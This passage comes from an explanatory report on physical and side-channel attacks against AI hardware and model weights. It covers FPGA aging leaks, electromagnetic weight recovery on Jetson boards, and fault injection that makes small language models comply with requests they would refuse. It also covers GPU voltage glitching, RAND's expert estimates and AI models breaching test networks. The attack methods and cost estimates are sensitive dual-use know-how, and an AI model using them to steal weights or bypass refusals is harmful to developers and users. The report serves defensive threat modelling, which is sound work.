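A customer can avoid these neighbors by renting the whole server. On F1, the largest virtual machine used all eight FPGAs, so it shared none of these links. By default, several customers' virtual machines may run on one physical server, but AWS's *Amazon EC2 Dedicated Instances* describes an option that keeps other customers' virtual machines off the server.

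Data left in memory is easier to deal with, because the provider can erase it. The 2024 study of data persistence found that users of the Open Cloud Testbed could read data that previous users had left in the board's DRAM, but it notes that F1 cleared this memory. On F2, the command that removes a customer's design also clears the memory inside and outside the FPGA, according to AWS's *Amazon FPGA Image (AFI) Management Tools*.

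Wiping an FPGA does not undo the aging of its transistors, and *Pentimento* (Drewes, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) showed that this aging can reveal a previous customer's data. A wire that holds a 0 for hours ages the transistors along it differently from one that holds a 1. After the victim leaves and the provider wipes the chip, the next customer can load a TDC sensor, time signals along the same wires and work out which value each one held. A malicious supplier could exploit the same kind of aging to wear out a chip early.

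The attacker has to know exactly where the victim's design kept the secret, which is realistic if the design is public. To spy on a previous customer, they also need to get the same FPGA. Drewes and colleagues suggest renting every available FPGA just before the victim leaves, and they themselves often hit the regional limit on F1 machines. An attacker who wants secrets from a design sold on AWS's marketplace has an easier task, because they can rent the design and age the chip themselves.

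This attack threatens weights built into the circuit as constants. Prompts, images, and any weights that the FPGA fetches from DRAM should leave a much weaker trace, because the same wires carry different values from one moment to the next. Large models need external memory for their weights, so the threat mainly concerns small networks and cryptographic keys.

### Checking the circuits that customers submit

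AWS can inspect a design before it runs. Giechaskiel and colleagues explain that F1 customers couldn't load a finished configuration themselves. Instead, customers submitted a nearly finished design, and AWS checked it automatically and generated the final version. One rule banned combinational loops, in which a signal feeds back into its own input without passing through a storage element. This blocked ordinary ring oscillators, which can serve as sensors or, in large numbers, waste power.

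The rule does not cover a TDC, because a TDC isn't a loop. Its delay chain can use the FPGA's carry logic, which ordinary designs use for addition. Moini et al. and Drewes et al. both ran TDCs on F1, so their designs evidently passed the checks. A stricter rule would have to distinguish delay chains from adders to avoid rejecting legitimate designs.

Power wasters can also get past the ban. Luo and colleagues put storage elements in their loops, so the loops no longer counted as combinational and passed the standard design checks. *Multi-Tenant Cloud FPGA* describes an attack that repeatedly writes to the chip's memory blocks, which is hard to ban because many useful circuits do the same. Giechaskiel and colleagues used an example design that AWS provides for their PCIe attack. The malicious part was the software that sent the traffic, so inspecting the circuit could not have found it.

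F2 also monitors power while the circuit runs. If a design draws more than the server can reliably supply, AWS disables the design's clocks. This protects the server from a circuit that draws too much power for a long time, but a 10-nanosecond strike may be over before the system reacts.

These gaps matter less while each FPGA has one tenant. Giechaskiel and colleagues describe the ban on loops as a way to protect the hardware, and a power waster on a rented FPGA mainly harms the customer who loaded it. To sell shared FPGAs, a provider would need much better checks. It could also keep tenants' circuits apart on the chip, or surround them with circuits that generate electrical noise, a defense Gnad and colleagues mention.

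### Planning for a service that doesn't exist

Researchers have been preparing for shared FPGAs for years. In 2020, Moini and colleagues wrote that sharing could lower costs and leave less of each chip idle. In October 2026, Etim and colleagues still described their results as applying to "an anticipated multi-tenant future". When AWS announced F1 in 2016, it said that "the FPGAs are dedicated to the instance" (reported in AIwire's *AWS Embraces FPGAs, ‘Elastic’ GPUs*, 2016), and it kept this arrangement when it launched F2 eight years later. The published attacks are a good reason for providers to keep FPGAs dedicated.

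The case for doing the research anyway is that providers need the results before they decide whether to let customers share chips, because they can't redesign the power supply once the chips are installed. The research has also been useful for today's services. Drewes and colleagues adapted a sensor designed to measure a neighbor's power use and used it to find a leak that affects customers who rent whole FPGAs.

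That is a good argument for funding the research, but not for including a co-tenant on the same chip in every threat model. A company that uses F2 can reasonably exclude this attacker, state that the reason is that AWS rents out whole FPGAs, and review the decision if that changes. It should still consider neighbors in the same server and customers who use the chip later. A university or company that runs circuits from several users on its own FPGA can't exclude this attacker unless those users trust one another.

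## Edge devices: attackers who hold the hardware

An attacker can get an edge device's chip by buying the smart camera, drone or robot that contains it, whereas an attacker in the cloud has to get near the victim's chip.

Physical possession matters mostly because it allows unlimited attempts. Suppose a fault has the desired effect once in 10,000 tries, and each try takes ten seconds, including a restart. Someone holding the device can expect to succeed after about 28 hours. On a server, the failed attempts would cause thousands of errors and crashes, and the operator would probably notice early.

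A device holder can measure the chip for weeks, practice on a second device and choose the model's inputs. Choosing the inputs helps with correlation analysis, which requires known inputs that a co-tenant usually doesn't have. Mohammadi and colleagues note that physical attacks are especially hard to detect and prevent on devices with little computing power, little tamper resistance or a tight budget. If a maker ships the same weights in 100,000 cameras, an attacker needs to open only one to extract them.

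The attacker who holds an edge device is often its owner. Most security features protect owners from other people, but a maker that wants to keep its model's weights secret, or to limit what the device does, has to protect the device from its owner. Encrypted storage can stop a thief who doesn't know the password, but it is less effective against the owner because the device has to decrypt the model whenever the owner uses it.

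### Recovering weights from radiation

The best evidence on weight theft comes from NVIDIA's Jetson boards, small computers for robots and cameras. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023; published at USENIX Security 2025) measured the electromagnetic radiation near the chip while it ran EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier with millions of weights.

The attack works because a chip can't add up all of a layer's products at once. It keeps a running total, which in the simplest case is

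*s*(*j*) = *s*(*j* − 1) + *w*(*j*) × *x*(*j*),

where *w*(*j*) is the next weight and *x*(*j*) the next input. An attacker who knows the previous total and the input is missing only the weight. They can find it by correlation analysis, with about 35,000 plausible values to test in the 16-bit version, and then move on to the next weight.

Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, extended the method to Tensor Cores, the units that GPUs now use for most AI arithmetic.

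| | *BarraCUDA*, Jetson Nano | *BarraCUDA*, Jetson Orin Nano | *Kraken*, Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | EfficientNet-B0, 16-bit weights | EfficientNet-B0, 8-bit weights | Two-layer image network, 8-bit weights |
| Recovered | 9,564 parameters from two layers | 316 weights from one layer | All 288 weights of the first layer |
| Measurements | Up to 20 million | 300,000 on average, up to 3 million | 100,000 to 300,000 on average |
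| Inputs | Known | Chosen | Chosen |

In all three experiments, the researchers knew the network's architecture and had studied how the chip's software runs it. *BarraCUDA* also assumes that the attacker has a second, identical device to practice on. Measuring took ten days on the Jetson Nano and one day on the Orin Nano. Lining up the recordings took another day or two, and the analysis took five to six minutes per weight.

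Parallelism normally hides a single weight among many other calculations, but the *Kraken* attack exploits some of it. A Tensor Core multiplies the same weight by 16 different inputs at once, so 16 results depend on that weight. Predicting their combined radiation gives a clearer signal than predicting the radiation from just one. By also combining results from different moments, the attack recovered one weight after just over 10,000 measurements.

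*Kraken* overstates its gain by comparing its figures with the "millions" of measurements that *BarraCUDA* required. On the same board, *BarraCUDA* needed 300,000 on average, and only the hardest weights needed millions. But *Kraken*'s attack succeeded against a chip that ran about 50% faster and used more parallel hardware, so even matching the older figure was progress.

The same researchers tested an attacker who doesn't hold the device. They recorded a desktop RTX 4090 running Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, from one meter away through glass. They assumed the attacker already knew seven neighboring weights and needed only the eighth. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first among 5,106 candidates in one test, fifth in another and twelfth in a third. The researchers say exploiting this leak is not yet practical. The recordings clearly showed how many tokens the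 model generated, so for now a distant eavesdropper learns about as much as a co-tenant who times the GPU.

NVIDIA acknowledged the *BarraCUDA* findings and recommended preventing physical access. A factory that guards its own robots can follow that advice, but a manufacturer whose customers are the possible attackers cannot. The manufacturer's software could instead process the weights in a random order, so that the attacker doesn't know when each weight is being used. It could also mix random numbers into the calculation, though this would slow the calculation somewhat.

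### How the cost grows with the model

Horvath and colleagues expect that attacking more layers of the 16-bit model wouldn't take more measurements. The analysis, however, grows with every weight. If *n* is the number of weights, *t* the analysis time for each and *g* the number of GPUs working in parallel, then

total time ≈ measuring time + *n* × *t* / *g*.

The table uses six minutes per weight, leaves out the measuring time and assumes a price of $0.50 per GPU-hour for illustration.

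| Weights | One GPU | 1,000 GPUs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,564, as in *BarraCUDA* | 40 days | 1 hour | About $500 |
| 5 million, a small image model | 57 years | 3 weeks | $250,000 |
| 7 billion, a language model | 80,000 years | 80 years | $350 million |

On these assumptions, an OC3 attacker, such as a criminal group, could afford to extract a small image model, while extracting the language model would take an OC5 budget. Horvath and colleagues similarly say that extracting all of EfficientNet-B0 was beyond their computing resources, but not beyond those of a well-funded company or state.

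Faster GPUs and fewer measurements per weight would make the attack faster, but deeper layers could make it far slower. In the 8-bit version of EfficientNet-B0, each running total in the deeper layers depends on four unknown weights, so the attacker has to test about 4.3 billion combinations instead of 256 values for a single weight. Feeding the network inputs that cancel out three of the four weights would avoid this, but the researchers haven't shown that it works beyond the first layer.

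This trick is much harder with language models. A user chooses words, and the model's embedding layer turns each word into a fixed list of numbers, so the attacker can't set individual inputs to zero. The *Kraken* paper estimates that an attacker might have to test up to 2⁴⁴ (about 18 trillion) combinations for each weight, and calls this feasible with enough computing power. That seems too optimistic, because at *BarraCUDA*'s rate of 35,000 guesses in six minutes, a single weight would take one GPU over 5,000 years.

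A more promising shortcut is to steal only the weights that aren't public. Many companies adapt an open model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. For a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 weights, a typical LoRA adds two matrices of 2,048 by 8, so an attacker who downloads the open model has less than 1% as many weights to recover. Each weight is still just as hard to recover, and the researchers did not extract a complete LoRA.

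The published attacks recovered the first layer, which is the least valuable part of the model. In an image classifier, this layer mostly detects edges and colors, and it looks similar in many networks.

### Recovering the architecture and the inputs

An attacker who doesn't know the architecture has to find it first. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey et al., 2025) did this for models running on Google's Edge TPU, an accelerator for small devices, on a Coral Dev Board. It recovered each layer's type, size and other settings from the chip's electromagnetic radiation with 99.91% accuracy. The tests included the widely used image models MobileNet V3, Inception V3 and ResNet-50.

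Earlier attacks compared the victim's radiation with recordings made in advance from known models, so they failed on unfamiliar ones. Kurian and colleagues recover the network one layer at a time. They run candidates for a layer on the device, compare the radiation from each with the victim's, and keep the best match before moving to the next layer. If each of 50 layers had 1,000 possible settings, there would be 10¹⁵⁰ possible networks, but this method would need only 50,000 comparisons. The number of comparisons grows with the number of layers rather than the number of weights.

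A press release on AlphaGalileo, *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, says the technique could "recreate a stolen AI model with 99.91% accuracy". That figure is the accuracy of the recovered layer settings. The attack doesn't recover the weights, so the thief would still have to train the model.

*TPUXtract* assumes an attacker who knows which software runs the model, can load their own models onto the device and can set the target model's weights to zero. The attacker doesn't need to know the architecture, the training data or the chip's internal design. An owner couldn't meet all three requirements on a locked product, and if the product were unlocked, they could probably copy the model file instead.

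The Edge TPU's radiation also reveals inputs. *Leaking at the Edge*, by Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, presents an attack that recovers them and points out that edge devices often process biometric data and medical images. Possessing the device helps less here, because a thief can't measure radiation emitted before the theft. The attacker has to measure it while the victim uses the device. A technician could do this by hiding a probe inside a clinic's scanner.

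### Why a simpler route usually wins

A hardware attack makes sense only if nothing easier would achieve the same goal. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *FATCAT*, build this rule into their threat model. In their experiments, hardware faults made small language models on two Jetson boards answer requests they would normally refuse, and made a robot arm move abruptly and dangerously. The threat model is a useful example because it describes the target as carefully as the attacker:

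- Adversary: the device's holder or someone else with physical access. They have no software privileges and send the model ordinary requests, but they can retry and reset the device as often as they like.
- Target: a device that runs only software the maker has approved and protects the stored weights from tampering. Its consoles and debug ports are disabled. It encrypts its memory but doesn't check it for tampering, and no separate filter checks requests or answers.
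- Goal: the model complies with a request it would normally refuse, while the device keeps running and the answer makes sense.
- Excluded: prompts worded to get around the model's refusals.

If the target lacked these protections, nobody would need a hardware attack. The table extends the rule from altering a model to stealing one.

| Missing protection | What the attacker can do instead |
|---|---|
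| Secure boot, which blocks unapproved software at start-up | Install software that reads or replaces the model |
| Tamper protection for stored weights | Put an altered model on the disk |
| Encryption of stored weights | Copy the model file |
| Closed consoles and debug ports | Log in and read or edit the weights |
| Encryption of memory outside the chip | Record the weights on the memory bus, as an interposer can on a server |

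A maker worried about theft needs both kinds of encryption as well as tamper protection, because a digital signature doesn't stop anyone from copying a file. Even the full set of protections isn't a guarantee. The *FATCAT* paper notes that researchers have defeated secure boot on other chips by injecting faults.

The rule also applies to the attacks the paper excludes. An owner who wants a forbidden answer would probably try rewording the request before opening the device. The paper reasonably leaves out prompt attacks because it studies hardware, but a device maker should include them in its threat model.

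Someone who wants a working copy of a model may not need its exact weights. According to Kurian and colleagues, the Coral board can run MobileNet V2, a small image model, on almost 400 images a second. If the device reveals its outputs, an attacker who holds it could collect over 30 million of them a day and train a copy on them. The device's maker can't stop this by blocking an account, as a cloud provider could.

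When a model's weights are public, an attacker has no reason to steal them and little reason to attack the model's refusals, since anyone can train them away. Horvath and colleagues explain that their attack matters where the weights are secret or where the model controls a physical device.

The evidence is weaker for models with secret weights. The researchers tested two open models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, whose weights an attacker can study in advance to choose a target. If the weights were secret, the attacker would have to find the sensitive parts by trial and error on the device, which the researchers didn't test.

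The robot result is more worrying, because an attacker can't gain control of someone else's robot by downloading a model. A person with brief access to the robot could leave it dangerous until the next restart. The researchers suggest that devices regularly check the weights in memory against trusted fingerprints. A robot maker could also limit speed and force with a separate controller that doesn't depend on the model.

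### Owners who attack the maker's limits

Some owners want to unlock capabilities that the manufacturer restricted. NVIDIA released the CMP 170HX in 2021 for mining cryptocurrency. The card uses the same chip design as the A100 data-center GPU, but NVIDIA restricted it to 8 GB of memory and disabled other features. *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* (Kate, November 10, 2026) describes how to turn it into an 80 GB card.

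NVIDIA records such restrictions in fuses, tiny on-chip elements that store permanent settings. Kate found that a voltage glitch, a brief disturbance of the chip's power supply, lets the owner change these settings, and NVLink worked afterward. Kate expects the same approach to unlock several other features, including MIG, but hasn't tested them all. Kate also reports that the modified cards run about 1.2 times as fast as an A100 because they use 120 to 126 of the chip's processors, while NVIDIA enables only 108 on the A100. Amir (2026) points out in *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* that the speed claim rests on a single benchmark.

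The motive is financial. Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU* compares the $2,500 card with a $20,000 A100. If a modified card were worth as much as an A100, an owner would break even with one success in eight attempts, even if every failure destroyed a card. An attacker trying to steal weights from someone else's server could hardly accept that failure rate.

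Here too, a simpler route came first. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* describes a software change that unlocked 64 GB. Popular AI's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX* (2026) explains that this driver patch is reversible and needs no soldering, but that unlocking the last 16 GB and the additional processors requires a permanent hardware change. The patch also left some arithmetic slow. In *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*, a July 2026 benchmark posted on NVIDIA's developer forum, cards with 64 GB unlocked still did 8-bit integer arithmetic at about a quarter of their 16-bit speed, whereas an A100 does it at twice its 16-bit speed.

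The glitch is good evidence that fuses alone don't stop a determined owner. According to Popular AI, other owners have reproduced it, though the results vary from card to card. *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU* (Leong, 2026) puts the price at $8. As with the published Rowhammer code, repeating the method takes much less skill than finding it. HardverFokusz.hu's *80 GB VRAM-ra hackelték az Nvidia bányászkártyáját* (2026) reports that Kate told NVIDIA before publishing, but a warning doesn't help much with cards that customers already own.

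The result is weaker evidence about other chips and other goals. It concerns one chip design, and newer GPUs may resist the same glitch. The attack didn't reveal anyone's weights or attestation keys. Many chips use fuses for security settings, such as whether a debug port is open. Changing those could give an attacker one of the simpler routes to a model, but that would have to be demonstrated separately. The glitch unlocked memory and processors that were already on the card, and it could not do the same for a card without them.

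That last point matters for proposals to control AI chips by building in limits that the buyer can't remove. Such a limit might still slow a buyer with many cards, because each card needs separate work. If a card took an hour, 10,000 cards would take about five person-years. But at $17,500 per card, the buyer would save $175 million, so the delay alone wouldn't deter a large buyer. If the limit has to withstand the maker's own customers, the maker would do better to leave the extra memory off the card.

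## Testing whether an attack is realistic

An experiment shows that an attack works on the researchers' hardware, under conditions they chose. To decide whether it would work against a particular deployment, ask five questions:

1. Can the attacker get the position that the attack needs?
2. Do the conditions in the paper match the deployment?
3. Does the result scale up to the real target?
4. Is there a cheaper route to the same goal?
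5. Would anyone notice in time?

The attacker's position is a sensible first check because it may only require reading a contract or a product page, while a question about scale can take days of calculation.

### Using the five questions

Some attacks require a position that an attacker can't rent. For example, nobody can build a voltage sensor beside another customer's circuit on AWS's F2 service, because AWS rents out whole FPGAs. Physical access is harder to rule out. RAND describes attackers who posed as overnight janitors to install keyloggers at a London bank, and others who incapacitated a guard and stole servers from a Chicago data facility, the site's fourth break-in in two years. Neither group attacked a chip, but both had enough physical access to try.

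Whether an attack is realistic against a large model depends partly on how the work grows with the model's size. Recovering weights from a chip's electromagnetic radiation takes longer with every weight, while a decryption key is the same size however many weights it protects. RAND reports that many people consider it infeasible to leak a full set of weights through a side channel, but that a leaked key could decrypt them. It cites an experiment in which researchers outside the room extracted decryption keys with $3,000 of equipment.

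As with edge devices, a hardware attack on any target makes sense only if nothing easier would work. Easier routes include misconfigured systems and employees. According to RAND, Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including passwords and keys, through a badly configured access token in 2023. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, illustrated the risk from employees in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024). If 50 employees can read the weights and each has a 98% chance of never leaking them, the chance that nobody leaks them is 0.98^50, or about 36%.

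A hardware attack can still be realistic when the attacker has an easier route to the same goal. The defender should close the easier route first, but doing so makes the hardware attack more attractive.

A threat model can safely assume that someone would notice an attack only if the attack leaves a specific trace, a log records it, and somebody reads the log in time. GPUThor needed about four days to find usable faults on a card with ECC, so an operator who checks memory errors once a week could miss it, while daily checks would probably catch it. Even well-funded organizations often miss attacks. Nevo says the attackers behind the SolarWinds breach, whose targets included Microsoft and the Pentagon, had about 14 months of undetected access.

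AI clusters may be harder to monitor than ordinary networks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis by a US think tank, warns that familiar monitoring tools may not keep up with the traffic inside a training cluster. Operators may also hesitate to stop a cluster and investigate, because leaving accelerators idle is expensive.

### Laboratory conditions that fail to carry over

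A paper's method section usually reveals whether the experiment resembles the deployment. Six conditions cause most of the trouble.

| Condition | How it shows in the method section | What may differ in the deployment |
|---|---|---|
| A profiled identical device | A "profiling" or "template" phase; training and test data from the same unit | The victim's chip, driver or provider |
| A known architecture | A "gray-box" attacker; a fixed list of candidate models | The victim's model may be on nobody's list |
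| A small model | A low parameter count; results for "the first layer" only | Far more weights, and errors that build up |
| No competing load | A dedicated machine; one request at a time | Other users' work adds noise |
| Protections off | ECC or the IOMMU disabled; administrator rights for the attacker | The operator may have turned the protections on |
| A developer kit | A "development" or "evaluation" board that runs any code | A finished product may be locked |

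Researchers have measured the effects of some of these factors. Switching cloud providers cut the accuracy of the GH200 attack from 94% to 72%, and changing the background load cut the score of the time-slicing attack from 94% to as little as 50%.

The list of candidate models can matter even more. If an attack identifies 94% of the models on its list correctly, but only 30% of real victims run a listed model, it is right for about 28% of victims. It may still name a model for the rest, and the attacker can't easily tell which answers are wrong.

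Testing an attack on a small model can hide the effect of errors. Suppose an attack recovers each weight correctly 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of making no mistakes is 75% for 288 weights, but less than 0.01% for 9,564. A copied model may still work with a few slightly wrong weights, but some attacks use each recovered value to find the next, so an early mistake can make all the later values wrong.

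A condition that looks artificial may be common in practice. GPUBreach, the attack by Lin and colleagues, needed ECC to be off, but some cloud providers rent out cards with ECC off, and most laptops and desktops don't offer ECC for their memory. Likewise, a test on a developer board is realistic for a robot maker that ships the same board unlocked in its product.

Announcements often omit the conditions an attack depends on. The University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* says the entire GPUBreach compromise takes under 20 seconds, which leaves out the roughly three hours of hammering needed to find each usable bit flip. The same page quotes Gururaj Saileshwar, one of the researchers, as saying the attack "affects every GPU user". The team confirmed the driver flaw on other NVIDIA GPUs, but an attacker can reach it only after corrupting the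 GPU's memory, which the team demonstrated on an RTX A6000.

Laboratory results can also understate a threat, because academics have less money and time than a state. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adds that independent researchers struggle to study side channels in AI hardware because the hardware's designs are secret. If nobody has published a successful attack on a particular chip, that may be partly because few people have been able to look for one.

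### What RAND's experts thought in 2024

For its 2024 report on protecting model weights, RAND asked experts how likely attackers at each OC level were to succeed with each of 38 kinds of attack. RAND published scores from 1 to 5, each standing for a range of probabilities. The table shows the ranges for RAND's two hardware categories and three others.

| Kind of attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
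|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side channels | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |
| Breaking a device's physical protections | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Exposed passwords and keys | 40–60% | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Known flaws in software that nobody updated | 40–60% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |

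RAND therefore treated side channels and attacks on protected hardware as realistic mainly for states. It considered direct physical access realistic from OC3 upward.

These figures count an attack as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if many steps remain. Each figure describes the most capable attacker at that level and covers one operation against one target. If three states each had a 30% chance of success and their results were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 66%.

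The rows also assume different victims. For most attacks, RAND assumed an average technology company with only widely available security measures. For an attack on a specific defense, such as tamper-resistant hardware, it assumed that the company had that defense. Exposed passwords therefore look especially promising partly because the assumed company has weak security. Thiergart (2025) estimated in a May 2025 talk, *Security*, that most leading AI companies had nearly met RAND's second security level or were approaching the third, though some were well below that. Against the better-defended companies, the gap between passwords and hardware attacks should be smaller than in the table.

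RAND describes the scores as a rough center of opinion. It interviewed about 30 experts, most of whom commented on only a minority of the attacks. Their answers varied particularly widely on side channels, and they agreed less about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower levels. The scores for hardware attacks are therefore least reliable for OC4 and OC5, the attackers most relevant to those attacks.

The closest later estimate is RAND's July 2026 report on algorithmic insights, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. The report still describes stealing full weights through a side channel as impractical, and keys and credentials as more feasible targets. But it rates the theft of ideas rather than weights, so its scores can't replace the 2024 scores. Its main workshop was in May 2025, before researchers published GPUHammer, TEE.fail or GPUThor. Only three of the 20 participants listed hardware security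 among their areas of expertise.

Those attacks weaken some, but not all, of the assumptions behind the 2024 figures. Since TEE.fail, cost no longer prevents a server's owner from stealing its attestation key, but an OC1 outsider still has to persuade an AI company to send its weights to the wrong machine. RAND also didn't score Rowhammer separately. A threat model should cite the table as 2024 expert judgment, alongside newer experiments.

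### Notices, scores and bounties

A flaw is almost certainly real if the vendor publishes a notice about it, because vendors have little reason to invent flaws, but the notice is weaker evidence of how serious the flaw is. If an attack is outside the vendor's threat model, the vendor may say only that it plans no fix, as happened with TEE.fail. A notice can also be out of date. According to BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer*, the Toronto team reported GPUBreach to NVIDIA on November 11, 2025, but NVIDIA had not updated its July notice when the attack became public the following April.

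Most severity scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. Under version 3.1, an easy attack that needs no account or help from the victim and gives the attacker complete control scores 9.8 if it works over the internet. The same attack scores 6.8 if the attacker has to touch the device. The lower score makes sense for a guarded server, but it is misleading for a camera maker whose customers are the possible attackers, because they can all touch the device. CVSS lets organizations adjust scores to their own circumstances, and the camera maker should do so before comparing flaws.

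High scores are also too common to help much in judging whether an attack is realistic. RAND counted almost 30,000 vulnerabilities that scored 9 or more over a decade, while a crowdsourced database listed at least 186 vulnerabilities from 2022 that attackers had exploited.

A bug bounty reflects what a flaw is worth to the company that pays it. Google paid Lin and colleagues $600 for reporting GPUBreach, and it sometimes pays $43,000 for a dangerous flaw in its Chrome browser. The German news site heise compared the two sums and concluded that Google doesn't consider GPUBreach particularly dangerous. That may be right about Google's own services, but a Chrome flaw threatens Google's own users everywhere, while GPUBreach exploits another company's driver and a third company's memory. The $600 is therefore weak evidence of the danger to a university whose students share A6000 cards.

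Known use outside laboratories is the strongest evidence that an attack is realistic, because it shows that the attack works in practice. The absence of known cases is harder to interpret because it depends on how likely the public would be to hear of one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that somebody has used a certain attack. If the public would learn of 90% of such cases, as it might with extortion, hearing nothing lowers the chance to about 2%. If the public would learn of only 10%, as it might with espionage, hearing nothing lowers the chance only to about 18%.

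States have long used side channels against equipment other than AI accelerators. RAND quotes a 1988 US Navy manual which says that foreign governments "continually engage" in attacks that exploit emissions from secure communications equipment. This is good evidence that intelligence agencies have the skills, but not that they have used them on AI accelerators, where the secrets contain much more data and an agency may have easier ways to get them.

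### Which defenses to pay for first

Security specialists disagree about how much to spend on hardware while simpler weaknesses remain. The case for securing passwords and software first rests on RAND's scores and the poor state of AI software. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that machine-learning infrastructure is "shockingly insecure". GPU firmware is usually unaudited, and the documentation for some essential tools warns against using them where security matters. RAND generally advises companies to complete one security level before investing in the next.

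The other side emphasizes defenses that take a long time to build. IAPS, which drew on 21 experts, wants governments to fund research into protecting AI chips from side channels. It argues that companies will underinvest because they don't bear the full cost of a breach, and that adding security to a finished data center is harder and more expensive than building it in from the start. This argument is stronger because chipmakers need years to add new features, a concern of the SL5 Task Force, which Thiergart co-leads.

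The Foundation for American Innovation supports part of this case. It finds that existing standards rely on inspection points that the networks between accelerators don't have, and that outside classified sites, the standards rarely require enough protection against electromagnetic leaks. However, its near-term advice is mostly about existing systems. It recommends isolating the networks that administrators use to manage servers, vetting firmware suppliers and restricting access to saved copies of models.

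The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Asher Brass-Gershovich co-wrote both the IAPS report and RAND's 2026 report. RAND generally advises working step by step, but it says a company that needs to rise several levels within a few years may have to start the slowest work immediately. A security team deciding what to do this quarter should remove exposed passwords, because that takes days and blocks attacks that even amateurs could carry out. A government deciding what research to fund has to consider chips that will go on sale years from now. If a defense takes four years to develop and the threat becomes serious in 2030, work has to begin in 2026, even though passwords are the bigger problem that year.

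Experts still disagree about whether shielded rooms and side-channel defenses are worth the money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted it, while most from intelligence agencies considered these defenses essential against states. The intelligence experts may know of attacks that the others don't, but they can't publish the evidence.

Some findings should change minds on each side:

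- Supporters of passwords and software first should give hardware more weight if investigators confirm a theft through hardware at a company with strong account security, or if testers hired to attack such a company find the hardware route cheaper.
- Supporters of early hardware funding should give it less weight if several years of incident reports show that even states keep getting in through accounts, software and employees. They should also reconsider if chipmakers show that firmware updates can fix the leaks quickly, because the argument about lead times would then be much weaker.

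Neither side can get most of this evidence while companies keep incidents private. IAPS notes that OpenAI didn't notify the authorities after a significant breach in 2023 because it believed the attacker had acted alone. IAPS proposes that AI companies and governments share reports of breaches and near misses. These reports would be useful whichever side is right, and sharing them would cost far less than redesigning a chip.

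### Whether AI can replace the expert

RAND's figures for OC1 and OC2 are low partly because these attackers lack skill, which AI might now provide. In May 2025, Thiergart described the discovery of one previously unknown Linux kernel flaw using OpenAI's o3 model as a milestone. By December 2026, models could break into an entire simulated company. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised its hardest test network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had not planted a way in, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

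Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, a twentieth of an OC1 attacker's budget. The model could still fail some of the time, since a model with a 78% success rate would succeed in all 12 runs in about one series out of 20.

The five questions apply to this test too. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A customer using the public version would face the safeguards, but a state with its own model or someone who had stolen the weights would not. The lack of defenders matters more for a company that watches its network closely.

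Tests in simulated networks don't measure physical attacks. In a simulated network, a model can try a command, see the result and easily try again. Someone attacking a chip has to obtain it, place a probe and deal with noise, and may destroy several samples. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* comes somewhat closer because it includes FrontierCyber tests, in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any in the top category. Finding a flaw in a device is also a different task from recovering the weights stored on it by measuring its power use.

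AI should help most with attacks that consist entirely of code. A co-tenant who uses Rowhammer or a timing attack never touches the hardware, so a capable model might adapt published code to a new card and run the whole attack. With physical attacks, AI can speed up studying the chip and analyzing the measurements, but not taking them. Suppose a team needs 180 days to work out how a chip's software runs a model and ten days to measure the chip. If AI made the study ten times faster, the total would fall from 190 days to 28, but it could never fall below the ten days of measuring.

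AI also makes the alternatives to physical attacks cheaper. If an attacker can gain control of a company's servers with $50 of computing, they have even less reason to buy a probe. For now, this probably matters more to accelerator security than any help AI gives with physical attacks, because several hardware attacks begin with control of the host software.

A direct test would be to give people without hardware training a real board and measuring equipment, let half of them use an AI model, and compare how many in each group recover a known set of weights. Without such results, cautious threat modelers can assume that OC1 and OC2 attackers can carry out published attacks that need only code. They can leave their estimate of the skill needed for physical attacks unchanged and set an early date to review it.

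## Three deployments worked through

The same evidence leads to different threat models for different companies. The three companies below, their sizes and their prices are invented, but the hardware is real and researchers have published the attacks. All three threat models have the same fields. Each company uses the questions about position, conditions, scale, easier routes and detection to decide which attacks to include.

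### A frontier developer with closed weights

An AI developer sells access to a model with a trillion weights of one byte each (1 TB). It rents a whole hall of servers with B200 GPUs and recent Intel CPUs. The hall's operator runs the host software and employs the technicians, but only the developer's code runs on the GPUs.

- Assets: the weights, then users' prompts and answers.
- Attacker positions: query-only user, control of the host software, physical access to the servers.
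- OC level: OC4 and below.
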